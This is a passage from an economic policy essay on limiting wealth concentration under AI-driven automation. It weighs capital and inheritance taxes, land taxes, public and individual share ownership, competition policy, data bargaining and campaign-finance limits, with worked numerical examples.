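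Trammell and Patel accept this drawback because they think hardly anything else would limit inequality. A flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts to everyone, would avoid it in the simplest version of their model, because the tax treats spending now and spending later alike. But it would redistribute income without changing who owns capital. Someone who saves nearly everything would pay little for decades while accumulating capital and the power that comes with it. The wealthy might also postpone their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

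Albrecht objects that workers may bear the burden of a tax on capital. In his benchmark model, savers require a certain after-tax return. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they consume instead of saving until capital becomes scarce enough for the pre-tax return to rise. Each worker then has less capital to work with, so wages fall.

Suppose an economy produces 100, its elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, and the government taxes income from capital at 20%. Ignoring depreciation, the return before tax must rise by a quarter, and the capital stock shrinks by 27%.

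| | Before the tax | After everyone has adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 70 | 63.6 |
| Owners' income after tax | 30 | 21.8 |
| Government revenue | 0 | 5.5 |

Even if the government gives them all the revenue, workers end up with 69.1 instead of 70. The loss grows with capital's share of income. If capital initially earned 60% of income, the same tax would cut wages by 28% instead of 9%.

This result depends on savers who stop saving when returns fall. Trammell expects people who accumulate almost regardless of the return to inherit the economy, and they would mostly bear a tax on their capital themselves. Under full automation, the return might also remain far above what savers require. If capital earned 20% after depreciation and savers needed 5%, a tax that took five points of the return would still leave them with good reason to invest, and workers would have few wages left to lose.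 Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, while wages are a large part of income, which is unfortunate for the majority because that is also when its votes are most likely to count.

### Inheritances and land

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and use the money to top up small ones, perhaps with a grant to every child. They expect this to reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive would, because people seem to care less about their heirs' spending than their own. They cite research suggesting that people would have spent around half of what they leave behind if they had lived longer.

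An inheritance tax is collected only when someone dies. In the earlier example, the minority's wealth grew by 9% a year and the majority's by 4%. If fortunes change hands every 30 years, a 76% tax at each death keeps the minority from pulling further ahead, even without counting the grants. If longer lives increase that interval to 60 years, the rate has to be 94%.

Taxes on land and natural resources avoid most of these problems, since nobody can reduce the supply of land or ship it abroad. But these taxes cannot raise more than land and resources earn. If an acre rents for $1,000 a year and the tax on it is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income. Urban land adds to that as long as people and businesses are costly to move, but its contribution would shrink if capital could go anywhere.

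Five percent of a vast economy could still support everyone. If output reached $8 million per person, that share would be $400,000 each. It would prevent poverty but barely change who owned the other 95%. The 5% ceiling might eventually rise if solar panels and robot factories covered so much of the planet that land became scarce.

### Capital that can leave

A tax on movable capital gives its owners a reason to invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other.

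Suppose an investor has 100 in each of two neighbouring countries and puts all returns in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5%, the investor earns 10 in the first year. The low-tax country holds twice as much capital as its neighbour once the total reaches 300, which takes a little over eight years. At a return of 100%, it takes about seven months.

Depreciation speeds things up, because the investor can let machines in the high-tax country wear out and build their replacements abroad. If r is the return after depreciation and δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, the low-tax country has twice as much after

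t = ln 1.5 / ln[(1 + r)/(1 − δ)]

years.

| Capital that wears out each year | Return of 5% | Return of 20% | Return of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | 2.2 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 30% | 1 year | 9 months | 5 months |

The last row uses roughly the rate at which graphics processors lose value. If capital lost value at that rate, capital flight would be fast even if returns never rose above today's level.

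Some capital stays in place today because a factory is worth little without workers nearby to run it. Automated factories could move to nearly empty regions, and perhaps to international waters or space. Governments would then compete for them by cutting taxes, and each might collect less than if they all agreed on a rate.

Big countries can sometimes force others to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from the US to foreign banks that failed to report their American clients, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Big countries risk little by making such threats because tax havens have few people and therefore small economies. With full automation, a haven's economy could grow large without more people. If a haven held 1% of the world's capital and attracted all new investment, it would hold half after 14 years if the annual return on capital were 5%,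 or after one year if the return were 100%. By then it might be too rich or too well armed to punish.

Trammell and Patel hope, though they call the hope tenuous, that AI will help governments monitor one another and make promises they can't break. Albrecht points out that even a perfect agreement would only stop capital from moving, and people could still respond by saving less. According to Carvalho, countries with no AI industry would also lose income tax revenue as wages fell, and would struggle to tax companies based in America instead. He recommends that democracies build their own AI systems, partly so that they have something at home to tax.

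### Owning a part of it

If capital becomes harder to tax, the majority might do better to own some of it before then. This idea has unusually varied supporters. Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Donald Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor Newsom among those who have proposed a public fund that holds shares in AI companies.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), presented as "early and exploratory", proposes a fund that would buy shares in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. By July, the Free Press Journal reported, OpenAI was discussing donating up to 5% of its shares to the government, but the two had not agreed on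 terms.

Hill and Menke calculate that 5% of the six largest AI companies would be worth about $800 billion. That is about $2,400 for each of 340 million Americans, and if the fund paid out 4% annually, everyone would get $94 a year. They also object that Altman's fund would eventually run out, and they want a permanent fund like Norway's, which now contributes more to the national budget than oil does.

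Sanders's bill would require AI companies to hand over half their stock. About seven in ten Americans supported the idea in a June survey, as reported in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). At Hill and Menke's valuations, half the stock of the same six companies would pay each American about $940 a year.

Even a permanent fund can lose ground to private owners. If it earns 10% a year and pays out 4%, it grows by 6%, while the holdings of private owners who reinvest most of their returns grow by 9%. A fund that started with half of all AI shares would own only 20% after 50 years, and one that started with 5% would own 1.3%. To keep its share, the fund would have to spend as small a fraction of its wealth as the wealthy minority does, which is hard to defend to voters who need the money now.

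The American government already owns shares in companies but has no fund to manage them. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals by October 2026, costing around $30 billion. The largest is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, bought for $8.9 billion. Its value rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion. Any income goes to the government with no set purpose, so the majority benefits only if politicians choose to spend it for their benefit. Trump has said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

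Individual accounts would put the shares in people's own names. Anthropic (2026) proposes extending the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns, first to young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could supply some of the money. Anthropic wants the accounts to start before any disruption is visible, because they need time to grow. At 7% a year, $10,000 becomes about $76,000 in 30 years but only about $28,000 in 15. People could withdraw money for retraining or moving house, so those who lost work first might have nothing left by the time wages disappeared permanently.

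AI companies have an interest in how such proposals turn out. Fortune (2026) found that many readers of OpenAI's paper doubted the company's motives. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a way to prevent a backlash and win favour with the government. A public that owns 5% of a company also has some reason to oppose rules that would lower the company's profits. These concerns don't make broad ownership a bad idea, but they are good reasons to be wary when a company offers shares in exchange for lighter regulation.

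### Closing the gap in returns and saving

Government could also try to help small investors earn the same returns as large ones. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest ordinary deposits more freely, or using taxes and regulation to push fast-growing private companies to sell shares to the public. But if banks invest more freely, taxpayers may have to cover larger losses when investments fail. Equal returns would also solve only part of the problem, because people with no savings would gain nothing and, in the earlier example, the growth gap fell only from five points to four.

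The state could limit saving directly by requiring very rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. If a fortune earns 10% and its owner must spend 6%, it grows by 4%, which is no faster than the majority's wealth if that also grows by 4%. The required share would have to rise with returns. Trammell and Patel describe this rule as a clumsy 100% tax on saving above a certain level, with the political advantage that it doesn't have to be called a tax.

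Owners might meet the spending requirement with what are really investments, such as research. They might also spend the money on politics. A billionaire who must spend $6 billion a year could easily fund several election campaigns, so the rule would have to exclude political donations. Otherwise, it could strengthen the power that makes inequality hard to reverse.

Trammell and Patel think a rule limiting how much poorer people can spend might be necessary, because without wages they could never rebuild capital they had spent.

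### Limiting what wealth can control

Carvalho wants competition policy to return to its original purpose. The Sherman Act of 1890 responded to fears that companies like Standard Oil would gain political power as well as raise prices. Since the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators have mainly asked whether a merger harms consumers. Carvalho argues that this test was reasonable for a merger between two mobile phone companies but is too narrow for firms that could supply much of the world's mental work.

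He would also have regulators check whether the same investor controls companies in different industries. Suppose an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. A regulator who checked market shares in each industry separately might never notice this control.

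Carvalho expects AI companies to fight such a policy with lobbying, lawyers and influence over how officials think. The public may have to rely on rivalries among the wealthy to get it passed. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Donors couldn't buy influence over these legislators by funding their campaigns, but the legislators may know less than elected ones and wouldn't have to answer to voters.

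Vincent and colleagues propose that people whose work AI systems learn from bargain collectively with AI companies. An organisation would negotiate for journalists, researchers and artists, and could withhold their work until a company agreed to pay for it, report how it was used, or accept limits on its use. Competition law can treat such groups as illegal cartels, so governments would need to exempt them. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given AI companies' political influence. They also doubt that freely available models would spread power if people still needed a lot of capital to profit from them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) also calls for collective licences and royalties.

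Like a strike, this works only while AI companies need new material from people. Each person's share may also be small. If a company with $50 billion in revenue divided 2% of it among a million contributors, each would receive $1,000. These organisations would have to form soon, while their members' work is still hard to replace.

Limits on political spending would protect every other measure. In the spending contest described earlier, the majority had to spend 0.43% of its wealth a year to match the minority at the start, and 5.2% after 50 years. If the law had capped both sides at the initial amount, that share would have fallen to 0.06%, because the majority's wealth grew while the cap stayed the same.

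American courts have blocked some limits on political spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending as a violation of free speech, and in 1981 it struck down a cap on donations to ballot measure campaigns. California therefore couldn't have capped donations to the campaign against its billionaire tax. Public campaign funding is easier to defend in court. Seattle gives residents four $25 vouchers that they can pass on to local candidates, which helps poorer campaigns reach voters without restricting anyone's speech. Limits on how many news outlets one person may own would make it harder for a single owner to dominate coverage, but they wouldn't help much against a group of owners who all oppose the same tax.

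### A payment or a share

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists a basic income, public funds and shared ownership as responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company says it is less certain about what would work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). A basic income can help people immediately, but a government can also take it away quickly.

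A government would find it harder to take away shares that people own than to cut an annual payment. Suppose everyone receives $20,000 a year. A legislature can cut that in an ordinary budget, or just not raise it. At 3% inflation, a frozen payment loses half its value in about 24 years without anyone voting to reduce it. If people instead own $400,000 of shares that yield 5%, they get the same income, but a government that wants to end it must take $400,000 of shares from every citizen. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and people who would accept a missed inflation adjustment would probably go to court to keep their shares.

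Ownership is still not completely safe. A government can tax the dividends heavily, and a founder with special voting shares can keep the company from paying any. People may also sell their shares, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using the money for an operation or a house.

Alaska has saved oil revenue in a public fund since 1976 and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund has grown to $91 billion, yet the dividend fell from more than $3,200 in 2022 to $1,200 in 2026. Residents own no individual shares in the fund, so the state can keep the capital intact while paying them less.

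| Measure | What it mainly changes | When it has to begin | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on capital | income, or ownership if people receive capital | before owners can block it or leave | a legislature, or one rival country with low taxes |
| Inheritance tax with grants | ownership | a generation before it is needed | a legislature |
| Land and resource tax | income | at any time | a legislature |
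| Basic income | income | when wages fall | a legislature, in any budget |
| Public fund | ownership by the state | while companies still need the government's goodwill | a legislature, or the fund's managers |
| Individual accounts | ownership | decades before wages disappear | a state that confiscates them, or holders who sell |
| Wider access to private firms | returns, and so ownership | while people still have wages to invest | a legislature or regulator |
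| Minimum spending rule | ownership, slowly | before fortunes pull far ahead | a legislature |
| Competition policy | control of companies | before mergers happen | regulators and courts |
| Bargaining over data | income and bargaining power | while AI needs new human work | AI companies, once they don't |
| Limits on political spending and media ownership | political power | before money decides elections | a legislature or the courts |

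### The case for waiting

Most of the deadlines in that table favour acting early, but early action could be a costly mistake. The best-known cost is lost growth. A tax that lowers growth by one percentage point for 50 years delays medicines and cheaper goods that would have helped the poorest people, and no later vote could undo that delay. However, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of growth, and that society should treat AI as a commons. Someone who agrees will count slower growth as a smaller loss, or as none.

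Governments might also prepare for the wrong future. Albrecht warns against basing policy on an extreme case in which labour earns nothing. If labour still earns 40 or 50% of income, familiar tools such as wage subsidies and training continue to work, and a heavy tax on capital could reduce wages needlessly. Anthropic says it can't forecast AI's abilities even a few years ahead. It notes that some measures suited to a temporary shock, such as paying firms to keep their staff, could do harm if the shock lasts, because they tie income more tightly to jobs.

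One way to limit both risks is to pass a law early that takes effect only under specified conditions. Anthropic suggests tying its proposals mainly to the unemployment rate, at levels of about 5%, 10% and beyond. For a capital tax, capital's share of income would be a better trigger, because wages can stagnate while everyone still has a job. A legislature could decide now that a tax begins when that share passes 60%, with a rate that rises as the share does. Workers would then not bear the cost of an unnecessary tax. But the wealthy minority would have years to get the law repealed before it took effect, so the trigger would be safest in a constitution or an international treaty.

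The danger of a state that owns everything is harder to prevent. Trammell and Patel admit that if only efficiency mattered, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the income. They don't think this would require central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could compete on the state's behalf. They favor keeping private property mainly because it spreads power. If the government owned every automated factory, whoever gained control of the government would control both the economy and the army, and citizens would depend on that person for their income.

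A smaller public stake carries some of the same risk. A government funded by dividends depends less on taxpayers, as an oil state does, and it profits when the companies it holds shares in face few competitors. Analysts told Mint that some of Washington's recent deals rest on untested legal authority, and one pointed out that nobody is in charge of the whole portfolio. Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly 20 years, thinks a good one needs consensus, discipline and strong governance, and finds all three scarce in Washington.

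If the government held shares without votes, politicians couldn't use them to run the companies, but the founders would keep all the control they had before. The government's stake in Intel came without a seat on the board. Individual accounts with voting rights would avoid giving control to either politicians or founders, as long as holders didn't all pass their votes to the same few fund managers. Several public funds with separate boards, some answering to states or cities rather than to the president, would offer similar protection. They would probably earn less than one large fund, especially if large pools of capital get better returns, but nobody could take control of all of them by winning a single election.
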